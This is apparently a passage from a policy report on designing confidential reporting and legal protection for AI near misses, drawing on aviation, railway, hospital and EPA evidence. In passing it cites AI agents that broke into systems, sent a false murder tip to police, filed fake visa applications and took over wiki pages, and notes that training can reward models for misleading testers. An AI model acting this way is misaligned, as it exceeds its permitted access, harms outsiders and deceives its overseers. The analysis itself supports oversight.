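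The Danish experience is good evidence for combining a duty to report with legal protection, as GovAI has proposed for AI, but it doesn't show that the recipient must be separate from the enforcer. Danish reports went to the aviation authority, which is a regulator, and controllers' reports also went to investigators employed by Naviair. Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, recommended the Danish approach to the Netherlands but added a separate body like ASRS, mainly because the Dutch inspectorate lacked the expertise to analyse human error.

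Denmark seems to have lost little by protecting people who report from punishment. SKYbrary reports that gross negligence and substance abuse are extremely rare in aviation incidents. In his foreword to GAIN's report, the psychologist James Reason writes that organisations that tried to separate honest mistakes from culpable acts judged only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events culpable.

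None of these figures shows whether reports arrived sooner. The 72-hour limit gave people a strong reason to report promptly, but a deadline can do that without a promise of immunity.

### Reporting and the chance of being caught

If pilots and controllers report to protect themselves, they should report more when they are more likely to be caught, whereas this should make little difference if they report because they trust the recipient.

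Michal Tamuz's *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987) examined what happened after the FAA introduced software at its regional control centres in the 1980s that automatically detected when two aircraft lost separation. Pilots sent more reports to ASRS, although the penalty waiver had not changed. This supports the earlier calculation, in which a waiver is worth only as much as the penalty that someone who stays silent should expect. The study compared reporting before and after the change, while the FAA was still rebuilding its workforce after the government dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers in 1981, so other causes are possible. But the explanation is plausible, and pilots' advisers reason the same way today.

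Flying's *Is the FAA After Your Ticket?* warns pilots that a newer automated system is catching more of their deviations. The FAA may pursue a pilot even if the controller said nothing, so the magazine recommends filing a report after every error. Another article in Flying says that the main pilots' union now advises its members to report even the most minor deviations before the FAA can act. The writer expects this to produce anxious pilots and too many trivial reports. Better detection can therefore bring in more reports but make the average report less useful.

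Protection alone also cannot explain the growth of ASRS, most of which came after the FAA narrowed the waiver. More flights, wider awareness and better detection could all have contributed.

### American air traffic controllers

American air traffic controllers could report to NASA in confidence from 1976, but few did so in later years. In 2008 the FAA, which employs them, began a separate scheme called the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which protects controllers from punishment for mistakes they voluntarily report. By early 2011 it was receiving about 250 reports a week, according to HeraldNet's *Reported errors double in air traffic control* (2011).

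*Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that this was far more than controllers had filed before. NASA receives copies, and ASRS officials told Rosenkrans that the reports had also become franker and more detailed. This is their opinion rather than a measurement, but they could compare the reports with those they had read over decades.

Controllers already had a confidential channel, so confidentiality alone had not been enough. The most likely explanation is that they worried more about their employer than about strangers learning their names. *Australian Flight Crews’ Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies* found the same fear among airline crews. Of those surveyed, 54 per cent lacked confidence that their organisation would treat honest mistakes fairly, and as a result they withheld safety information or reported it selectively. Their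 main reason was fear of reprisal from their employer. The survey relies on crews' own explanations, however, and fear of an employer is a more flattering reason for keeping quiet than embarrassment or laziness.

ATSAP also led to a dispute about why the number of recorded controller errors doubled as the scheme spread. Randy Babbitt, then head of the FAA, told a congressional panel that the new protection had caused the increase and pointed out that no American airliner had had a fatal crash for almost two years.

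If Babbitt was right that controllers were only reporting more of their errors, the number of errors recorded by computers should have stayed about the same. But AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* reports that Congress's auditors and the transport department's inspector general both found that error rates had also risen at centres with computerised reporting. Centres that guide high-altitude flights recorded a 39 per cent increase. The FAA had meanwhile changed some of its definitions, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was real, but Babbitt's explanation could not account for all of it. *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (Guzzetti, 2012), an audit by the inspector general's office, called for better oversight, accountability and transparency in the scheme.

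Counts alone generally cannot show whether mistakes have become more common or are being recorded more often. Belgium's air traffic control company, skeyes, recorded 51 breaches of the minimum separation in 2023 and 70 in 2025, an increase it attributes to better measurement. It also received 2,029 reports of safety events of all kinds in 2025, about 20 times as many as 15 years earlier, which it calls a clear sign of its safety culture. Both explanations may be correct, but the company would have seen similar numbers if its controllers had started making more mistakes.

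### Railways, where evaluators also measured accidents

A better study would measure accidents as well as reports. The US Federal Railroad Administration tried such a study with its Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which started at four pilot sites between 2007 and 2010. Workers report near misses to a neutral outside body, and neither the railway nor the regulator punishes them for qualifying events. A team of workers, managers and regulators at each site then studies the reports and recommends fixes.

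*Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (Ranney and Raslear, 2012) reports results for one of the older sites. After two and a half years, the site was moving 31 per cent more railway cars between incidents than before, so incidents per car had fallen by about 24 per cent. The paper also found fewer disciplinary cases and better relations between workers and managers.

This is stronger evidence of a safety benefit than any count of reports, because derailments are hard to hide and the figure adjusts for the amount of traffic. However, it comes from a single site, where accident rates can rise or fall by chance. The fall in disciplinary cases is weaker evidence, because the scheme itself stopped managers from punishing some of the events that workers reported.

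The evaluation also tested all parts of the program together, so the improvement might have come from workers' willingness to report, from the teams that fixed the problems, or from managers who paid more attention to safety because evaluators were watching. This uncertainty matters less to a railway deciding whether to join than to an AI reporting body that could promise confidentiality but not require a developer to set up a team or carry out its recommendations.

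### Hospitals, where most harm went unreported

In 2012 Daniel Levinson, inspector general of the US health department, published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Unlike the aviation studies, his study began with an independent list of events. Reviewers had examined the medical records of a sample of Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008 and identified those harmed during their care. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event.

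All the hospitals had reporting systems, but staff had reported only an estimated 14 per cent of the events. For 62 per cent, hospital administrators said that staff had not seen the event as something to report. The other 25 per cent or so were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

Staff were reporting to their own hospital, not to a prosecutor, so fear of the law is not an obvious explanation. Many had apparently assumed that a known complication or an expected side effect did not count as reportable. One weakness of the administrators' account is that it is less awkward for a hospital to say that its staff misunderstood the rules than that they were afraid. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, however, lists fear of blame among the barriers that earlier studies had identified, along with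 too little feedback, lack of support and a belief that reporting changes nothing. The same studies found that a list of events to look for and a quicker form both help.

Staff can also fail to report particular kinds of problem. Hudson describes a 1990 study by Trommelen at a petrochemical company, where reported near misses had different underlying causes from accidents. Workers tended to report faulty hardware, which they thought somebody could fix. They reported fewer problems with organisation or conflicting goals, apparently because they saw these as part of life. An AI developer's staff might likewise report a broken network filter but not the deadline that led them to skip a check.

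Reporting can work much better in other circumstances. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. But a bird strike is easy to recognise, it often leaves physical evidence, and nobody blames the pilot. At least ten reporting systems besides the main one also contribute, so a strike that one person doesn't report may still be recorded.

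A high reporting rate would still not prove that patients or passengers were safer. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* notes that reviews have consistently found little evidence that reporting systems improve patient safety. Supporters of "safe spaces", where health workers can speak to investigators in confidence, hope these will do better, but the article notes that nobody has tested this. Hospitals may have been slow to act on the reports they received, in which case more reports alone would have done little to improve safety.

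### Companies that report their own violations

Pilots, controllers and nurses report as individuals, but most proposals for AI expect companies to report. Economists have studied reporting by companies in theory, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried it.

The standard theory comes from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a company has broken a rule and faces a 10 per cent chance of a $10 million fine, so its expected fine is $1 million. If the government fines companies that confess slightly less than $1 million, this one will confess. Breaking the rule still costs about as much as before, so the offer barely weakens deterrence, and the government no longer has to find the companies that come forward. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they replace the chance of a large fine with a smaller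 fine they can predict.

A full waiver lacks this advantage, because a company that plans to confess would face no fine and so have less reason to obey the rule. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a reduced fine is therefore better. But the difference almost disappears for well-hidden events. If outsiders have one chance in a thousand of discovering the violation, the fine for confessing has to be below $10,000, which is practically a waiver for an AI developer.

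The EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, has some of these features. The agency waives the punitive part of a fine if the company found the violation through systematic checks, promptly reported it, fixed it and met several other conditions. A company that found the violation by chance can still have the punitive part cut by 75 per cent. In both cases the agency can reclaim whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

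In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both pressure and leniency seemed to increase disclosure, but the study did not assign facilities to these conditions at random, and regulators may have been targeting those with more violations to disclose. Still, it compared many facilities under different degrees of pressure, which makes it more informative about companies than the Danish figures.

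*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), a later study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that had disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these facilities, which gave companies another reason to disclose. The improvement may partly reflect the kind of company that volunteers, since one that is already fixing its problems is more likely to disclose violations.

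In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found itself. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and many concerned failures to keep records or file reports. A near-miss scheme is meant to collect small events only if they could have become large ones, which is rarely true of a late form.

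The EPA's experience counts against the strongest argument for separating reporting from enforcement. Companies reported violations to the agency that could fine them, presumably because it had published its terms and they could predict what it would do. But this does not show that they would have been equally frank about why the violations happened. A company can meet the EPA's conditions by identifying and fixing a violation, while a useful near-miss report also has to explain what people misunderstood. Lawyers are likely to resist that even when there is no fine.

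### What carries over to AI

No AI scheme appears to have published comparable figures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI. None of the American and European reporting duties described earlier gives a company immunity in return for a report, and SAFE is still a draft. Predictions about AI developers therefore depend on the older evidence.

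Given that evidence, credible protection would probably bring in some reports that developers would otherwise withhold. The results are similar for Danish controllers, American controllers and companies dealing with the EPA, although each could have another explanation. It is less clear that protection would work without pressure to report. The EPA's policy drew more disclosures where enforcement was active, Denmark made failing to report an offence, and American pilots filed more reports when they were monitored by computer.

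AI developers face much less of this pressure, because outsiders have no equivalent of radar to detect an attempt that a developer's own filter blocks. Overlapping duties to report, like Denmark's, might partly substitute for it. Several AI tests have involved a second organisation that could have noticed a problem. For example, Anthropic ran its security tests with an evaluation partner, and a cloud firewall caught Alibaba's agent. If both parties had to report, and each kept its protection only by doing so, neither could safely rely on the other's silence. This would not help with tests that a developer runs entirely on its own computers.

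People also cannot report what they have not noticed, even if they are protected from punishment. A pilot usually knows when he has had a near miss, but a nurse may not recognise a complication as reportable, and a developer may have thousands of test transcripts that no one has read. Better monitoring would help more in such cases than a promise of immunity, as the Philadelphia tip showed.

The EPA's two discounts offer a way to encourage that monitoring. An AI scheme could give the most protection to developers that find near misses through regular searches of their logs, and less to those that find them by accident or hear about them from a victim. A duty to report can discourage developers from looking for near misses, and the extra protection would offset this. An enforcer would still have to check that the searches were real.

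If governments or companies start a scheme, they could measure its effects better than aviation has. Levinson's method would transfer well to AI, with independent reviewers taking a random sample of a developer's test transcripts, identifying the near misses, and checking what share the developer had reported. Doing this before and after a change in protection would separate a rise in reporting from a rise in dangerous behaviour. Reviewers could also record when each event happened, when the developer noticed it and when the developer reported it, since protection can be expected to directly shorten only the time between noticing and reporting.

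A comparison group would be harder to find, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and their tests change every few months. The scheme could cover some kinds of test before others, so that researchers could compare reporting rates for tests covered and not yet covered over the same period. Developers would have to let outsiders read transcripts that reveal what unreleased models can do, and none has an obvious reason to agree to that for a study.

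## Who reports, and what legal protection can be promised

ASRS mainly protects individuals, but an AI near miss is rarely caused by one person. The misunderstanding behind Anthropic's break-ins, for example, involved both the company and its evaluation partner. If someone had noticed the open connection in time, an engineer, Anthropic or the partner could have reported it. Each would have faced different risks and needed a different promise of legal protection.

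### What three kinds of reporter know and fear

| Reporter | What they know | What they fear | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | What the staff misunderstood, which checks they skipped and why | Dismissal, a lawsuit over trade secrets, colleagues guessing who wrote the report | A ban on retaliation, and permission to share confidential information with the reporting body |
| Developer | The full logs, and whether other tests had the same flaw | Fines, lawsuits, bad publicity, helping rivals | A penalty waiver, and limits on who can obtain or use the report |
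| Deployer or outside researcher | What the agent did outside the developer's own systems | Losing access to the model, a claim for breach of contract, an accusation of hacking | Contracts that permit reporting, and protection for research done in good faith |

A government can protect pilots who report by waiving penalties, but a waiver would do almost nothing for software engineers, because they need no licence and regulators rarely fine them personally. Their employer is a greater threat to them, so an AI scheme would need either a law like Denmark's or an agreement from each developer not to punish staff who report, as employers gave in the American railway scheme.

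A developer could also sue an engineer for revealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who told a private reporting body about an AI model's blocked escape attempt might meet neither condition. Developers could remove this obstacle themselves by adding a sentence to their employment contracts that permits such reports.

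The developer's own legal position is uncertain. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers over whether to hold developers liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), Federal Trade Commission rules or new laws. The CFAA mostly punishes intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent breaks into a system. A report stating that engineers had seen the agent exceed its limits before could help a prosecutor argue that the company knew what would happen. Until courts settle the question, developers' lawyers have reason to keep such statements out of reports.

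Deployers and outside researchers often have the best view of an agent's effects, as the two researchers who found the German wiki did. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules or close their accounts.

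If several people report the same event, each should probably earn protection only for themselves, which is how ASRS now works. Otherwise a developer could get a waiver because one of its engineers admitted something its lawyers had refused to admit.

### Safety reports and whistleblowing

A whistleblower accuses someone of wrongdoing and wants an authority to act, whereas someone who files a confidential safety report describes an event, often including their own mistake, so that others can avoid repeating it. A whistleblower law would give limited help to an engineer who reported forgetting to check a network connection. It might stop the employer from punishing the engineer for talking to the government, but usually not for the mistake itself.

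Congress has been considering such a law for AI since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the act would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation for disclosing an "AI violation" or a security weakness that could let outsiders steal AI technology. An AI violation is a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. People would have six years to file a claim, and the act itself offers no financial rewards.

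Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The act would leave out many near misses. If a filter blocked an agent and the developer then fixed the underlying flaw, there may be neither a violation nor a failure to respond. California's SB 53 already protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their jobs involve managing serious safety risks. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it is unclear whether it would protect a report to an independent body.

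A reporting body would still benefit from a good whistleblower law, because someone who reports a hazard in confidence and sees nothing change may eventually want to accuse the company openly.

### Open models and other agents

Most proposals concentrate on a few large developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this focus would miss much of the danger. They summarise a memo on New York's RAISE Act for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. Whether the act covers a developer depends on the computing power and money behind its models. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls.

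Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should extend to everyone in the deployment chain, partly because anyone can download and run open-weight models. The original developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so it has nothing to report. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They also cite evidence that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026.

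This is right about what a developer can observe, but it makes protection harder to design. A criminal who releases a worm will not report it, whatever the terms. The useful reports would come from victims, hosting companies and small businesses whose own agents misbehave. A small business may have no lawyer to work out whether it qualifies for a waiver. Matias and Zhang want cheaper ways to report, because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. A short form and a plain promise of confidentiality might help these reporters more than an elaborate legal privilege.

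Training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, so a developer that relies on a model's own account of an event may file a false report in good faith. The reporting terms should protect such a report if the developer corrects it after learning the truth.

### What each protection stops

Suppose that, before the break-ins, an Anthropic engineer had written, "We assumed that our partner had disconnected the test machines, and nobody checked." A reporting body would most want admissions like this invented one. Several legal protections could apply to it.

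Under a penalty waiver like the one in ASRS, a regulator can still find a violation but does not impose the penalty. The waiver does not make the report secret, and a victim could still sue.

A bar on use lets an enforcer read a report but not rely on it in a case. If the bar covers only the report itself, an enforcer who has read it can still ask for the evidence it mentions, such as network settings, and build a case from that. The FAA's rule for ASRS also bars the use of information derived from a report. However, it is hard to prove where an investigator got an idea, so it is safer if the enforcer never sees the report.

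Privilege goes further, because it can stop a plaintiff or prosecutor from obtaining the report at all, but it does not protect the underlying facts. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction for communications between companies and their lawyers in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A plaintiff could still ask the engineer under oath whether anyone had checked the connection, and could obtain the company's network logs, its emails with the partner and the victim's own records.

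Without a special privilege for safety reports, companies try to protect them with ordinary legal privilege, which is unreliable. After hackers stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, a judge ordered the bank to hand over an outside firm's technical report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. Trying to preserve legal privilege can also damage the investigation. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from putting findings or recommendations in writing. A privilege for safety reports could make more lessons available by removing this reason not to write them down.

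An exemption from public-records requests stops newspapers, rivals and members of the public from obtaining a report that a government agency holds. The agency can still share the report with other parts of the government, and a court can order its release. An AI law could copy the wording of an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June. The amendment would require officials to withhold certain voluntarily shared information "without discretion", so that an agency could not decide to release it later. A private body would need this protection only for copies it sent to an agency, because federal public-records law does not apply to private bodies.

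Protection from subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence, matters to any body that keeps reports. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that federal regulators can compel both in civil investigations. Shielding the reporting body would stop enforcers and plaintiffs from getting developers' admissions from it, but they could still subpoena the developer for its own copy of the evidence. Congress can also issue subpoenas, and a future Congress could change the law.

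Congress has already combined several of these protections in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The law exempts companies' reports to the federal government from public-records laws and keeps the reports, and any drafts prepared solely for them, out of court. It also generally forbids federal and state agencies to regulate a company using information obtained only from its report. Regulators and litigants can still use other evidence. Mondaq's *The Shifting Nature of Cyber Incident Regulatory Reporting Obligations* recounts that the government proposed detailed rules in March 2024 and met objections that the reporting requirements were too complex and sweeping. Because the objections concerned those requirements, the protections may be easier to copy than the duty to report.

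### How state courts narrowed a medical privilege

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 to encourage hospitals to share accounts of medical errors with patient safety organisations, which are outside bodies that analyse the accounts but cannot punish anyone. The act makes the material that hospitals prepare for these organisations privileged in federal and state courts. It also forbids hospitals to punish employees for reporting in good faith.

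The privilege does not cover a patient's medical record or information that a hospital keeps separately from its reporting system. A judge may release privileged material for a criminal case if it contains evidence of a crime and the information is not reasonably available elsewhere.

The main trouble came from state reporting laws. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who had died after spinal surgery wanted a nurse's report of the event, which the hospital had put in its federally protected system. Kentucky's supreme court held that the federal privilege did not cover information that state rules required hospitals to record. In 2016 the same court allowed hospitals to keep such material privileged if they had met those state requirements in another way.

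Florida's supreme court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). Florida's voters had given patients a constitutional right to records of medical errors, and the court ruled that the federal act did not override it. In 2024 a federal appeals court took a broader view of the privilege, so the outcome can depend on which court hears the case.

Hospitals kept using the scheme. The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, although uncertainty about the legal protections remained a problem. An imperfect legal privilege can therefore attract participants, at least where they find the analysis useful.

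For AI, the Kentucky and Florida cases show a conflict between two popular proposals, compulsory reporting to states and confidential reporting to an independent body. If a state requires developers to report near misses, a court may decide that a federal privilege doesn't cover accounts written to meet that requirement. Each extension of compulsory reporting could then reduce what stays confidential. The simplest solution is for the developer to give the state a short factual notice of what happened and when, and give the reporting body a separate, privileged explanation of why. Congress would have to specify that the explanation stays privileged even if it repeats facts from the notice.

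### Authorities that a federal promise does not bind

A federal agency can normally promise leniency only for itself. State attorneys general enforce their own states' laws, and California's attorney general is already investigating OpenAI. Congress could override some state laws, but the Florida case suggests that it would need to do so very explicitly.

New York may be especially reluctant to offer protection. In 2023 the state's Department of Financial Services refused to add a safe harbour to its cybersecurity rules because it thought one unnecessary. The same department will contain the office that receives reports under the RAISE Act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the business lobby, objected to the refusal, but it wanted protection for companies that could show they complied with the rules, rather than protection in return for reporting a failure.

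Private plaintiffs are not bound either, unless a statute limits their claims or the evidence they can use. Nor are investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *Cyber Reporting Considerations*, a law-firm newsletter, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it would matter to a reasonable investor. Most near misses will not meet that test. But a company that advertised its strong controls while confidentially reporting the same serious failure every month could face a claim that it had misled shareholders. This is a practical concern for Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares to the public, according to Hoefer's article.

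Foreign authorities can demand reports of their own. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets EU regulators share incident information with their American counterparts. The article requires a confidentiality arrangement between the authorities, but such an arrangement does not bar enforcement. A developer could tell an American reporting body about an event in confidence, report it to Brussels as EU law requires, and then face an American regulator that had received the facts from Europe.

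A promise of confidentiality can fail if it has no legal backing, as happened with an oral-history project at Boston College. Researchers promised former Northern Irish paramilitaries that their interviews would stay confidential until the interviewees died. In 2011 the US government demanded some of the interviews on behalf of the United Kingdom, where police were investigating a murder. American courts upheld part of the demand, and the college had to hand over recordings. An AI reporting body should therefore tell reporters which promises have the force of law and which authorities they bind.

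### The 2015 information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest existing US protection for companies that warn one another about attacks. It protects them from lawsuits for sharing signs of an attack, or defences against one, if they follow its procedures. It also provides an antitrust exemption, keeps the shared information out of public records and limits how regulators can use it. The Act was part of the legal basis for the kind of exchange that SAFE's founders want to extend to AI.

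The act would protect only some of the information in reports of AI near misses. It would probably cover technical details of how an agent exploited a weakness, but probably not an account of a false murder tip or of managers ignoring a warning. More importantly, it protects the sharing of information, not the conduct that the information describes. OpenAI could use the act to share a description of its agents' methods, but that would not stop Hugging Face from suing over the break-in.

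Congress has also let the protection become unreliable. The act lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it. Goodwin's *White House Makes Cyber AI Policy Push* (2026) describes it as in effect in April 2026, and Faegre Drinker (2026) warned in September that its liability protections would expire on 30 September unless Congress acted. The act was still in force in mid-November, but Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) reported that it was due to expire in December. A company deciding whether to set up a reporting process that will run for years cannot rely on protection that is extended a few months at a time.

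Even stable legal protection may not be enough to get companies to report. When the White House was promoting liability protection in 2015, the Department of Homeland Security admitted that such protection would not automatically persuade companies to hand over the data the government wanted (Serbu, 2015).

### The White House offer of November 2026

In October the Super Intelligence Force threatened developers that were slow to report. On 12 November it discussed leniency, but news reports disagree about who would benefit.

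Bloomberg quoted an unnamed official as saying that the task force had urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer. In the account relayed by Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet, the purpose was to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. The official said that agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

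CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes options for critical-infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to reveal weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes liability relief for victims, and quotes a statement about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place" before AI changed the risks.

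The quoted statement is better evidence than an anonymous official's summary, and it clearly concerns companies attacked by AI. On that reading, Hugging Face might have received leniency for being hacked, but OpenAI would have received none for reporting that its agents had done it. An AI company can also be the victim of an attack, which may explain Bloomberg's version. Developers should not assume that the offer covers failures of their own agents until an agency publishes terms that include them.

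Even the broader version would be a weak promise, because it relies on agencies to hold back voluntarily and changes no law. The federal government usually has five years after a violation to seek a civil penalty, so an agency could wait for a 12-month pause to end and then act, unless its policy permanently covered incidents reported during the pause.

The government has also sent developers conflicting signals. In its October statement, the task force said it expected them to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has said it will work with the Justice Department and the FTC to enforce existing laws, and also mentioned the SEC, as The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push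 AI* reports. The FTC's chairman sits on the task force. A company reporting to the task force would be in much the same position as a pilot reporting to the FAA in 1975.

### Southwest Airlines and the missed inspections

The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme offers companies leniency for reporting violations to the enforcer itself. An airline that discovers it has broken a rule can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out. The violation must be inadvertent and must not suggest that the airline is unfit to operate. The airline also has to stop the violation immediately and make a lasting fix that the FAA accepts.

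In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights since the inspections fell due. Under the programme's terms, Southwest should have grounded them until it had inspected them. It flew them 1,451 more times over the next eight days, and the FAA's chief maintenance inspector for the airline allowed it. Southwest later found cracks in six of the planes.

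The transport department's inspector general concluded that the FAA inspector had become too close to Southwest. The airline's manager for regulatory compliance was a former FAA employee who had once worked for the inspector. The inspector had encouraged Southwest to use the disclosure programme, which would have let it escape a penalty. Two other FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, reported the problem. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million in March 2008, and Boutris and Peters testified to Congress the following month. Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

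The programme's written terms prohibited what Southwest did. They failed because one official, with little supervision, could accept a disclosure and decide that the airline had met the conditions. The inspector general recommended that a more senior manager review each disclosure before the FAA accepted and closed it. The same danger would exist in AI if officials who depended on a developer for access to its models also decided whether it deserved leniency. The abuse was exposed only because two employees were willing to accuse their own agency, which shows why confidential reporting cannot replace whistleblowing.

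### Whether companies could launder negligence

Critics of legal protection worry that other companies would deliberately do what Southwest nearly got away with. A developer could run careless tests, report each failure and use the receipts to claim immunity. The frankest account of what went wrong would be privileged, so victims could not use it in court. The developer might also spend less on prevention, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts for a full waiver.

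Supporters usually reply by proposing reporting deadlines, exclusions for recklessness and harm, and loss of protection if the company fixes nothing. The table applies a simple version of these terms to events from 2026, with a deadline of ten days after the developer discovers the event. It assumes that no outsider was harmed, that the developer was not reckless, and that the developer told the reporting body when it told the affected party.

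| Event | Reported within ten days of discovery? | Harm to an outsider? | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Yes, in nine days | No, a spam filter caught it | Yes, unless reckless |
| Visa applications | Probably | None known | Probably |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Yes | No |
| German wiki | No, officials had known for weeks | Yes, agents took over pages and a moderator had to remove some | No |

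These terms would have denied protection for the worst events, which weakens the objection. But the exclusions also make the scheme less attractive to a nervous company. A developer often cannot know in the first ten days whether an outsider suffered harm, so it might delay a report until its lawyers were sure. The terms could avoid this by keeping the early report confidential even if the developer later turned out not to qualify for a penalty waiver.

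Like a duty to report, a deadline that starts on discovery can reward a developer for not looking for problems. ASRS partly avoids this because its deadline can run from when a pilot should have known of the violation. For AI, "should have known" could mean the date by which a reasonable search of the test logs would have found the event. Under that rule, Anthropic might have lost its protection for the Philadelphia tip, which it took 72 days to notice. The rule would push developers to monitor their tests, but it would also lead to disputes over how quickly a company can search hundreds of thousands of transcripts.

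Privilege could make recklessness harder to prove. Forgetting to disconnect a test machine is probably careless the first time, but may be reckless after several warnings. The best proof of those warnings could be the company's own earlier reports, which the privilege would hide. A law could require developers to keep an unprivileged record of each hazard they had identified and when they fixed it. A plaintiff could then use the record to prove that the company knew about the hazard, without seeing the confidential explanation of how it arose.

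The developer should also have to prove that it qualifies for the waiver. American pilots produce their stamped strip only when the FAA brings a case. Similarly, a developer facing a fine could show the enforcer its receipt and evidence that it had fixed the problem and checked that the fix worked. If it could not, it would lose the waiver. The reporting body would not have to judge the developer or reveal the report's contents.

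Other conditions could address victims' interests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes offering immunity in exchange for outside audits and public disclosures, and a separate compensation system that does not require proof of fault. If the two were combined, victims could get compensation without showing who was careless, so keeping a report privileged would disadvantage them much less. Developers would still have to pay into the compensation fund, and charging more to those whose agents caused more damage would preserve some of their incentive to prevent it.

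## Where the body would sit and how it would handle a report

Legal protection is of little use unless somebody can receive the reports, understand them and keep them secret. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The last column of the table shows what each choice would be for a near-miss body without enforcement powers.

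| Design choice | Options | For a near-miss body |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Employees, developers, deployers and researchers send; a host without powers receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, although many failures of agents are also security events |
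| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, harm | Mainly near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary, or compulsory with limits on use |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing and publishing lessons |

Wei and Heim then looked at nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. Regulators usually ran the compulsory systems, and agencies without regulatory powers usually ran the ones meant for learning. Few systems pursued both goals, because the goals require opposite designs. A regulator may also avoid inviting reports that make its own work look bad, which Wei and Heim think is less of a problem for other agencies.

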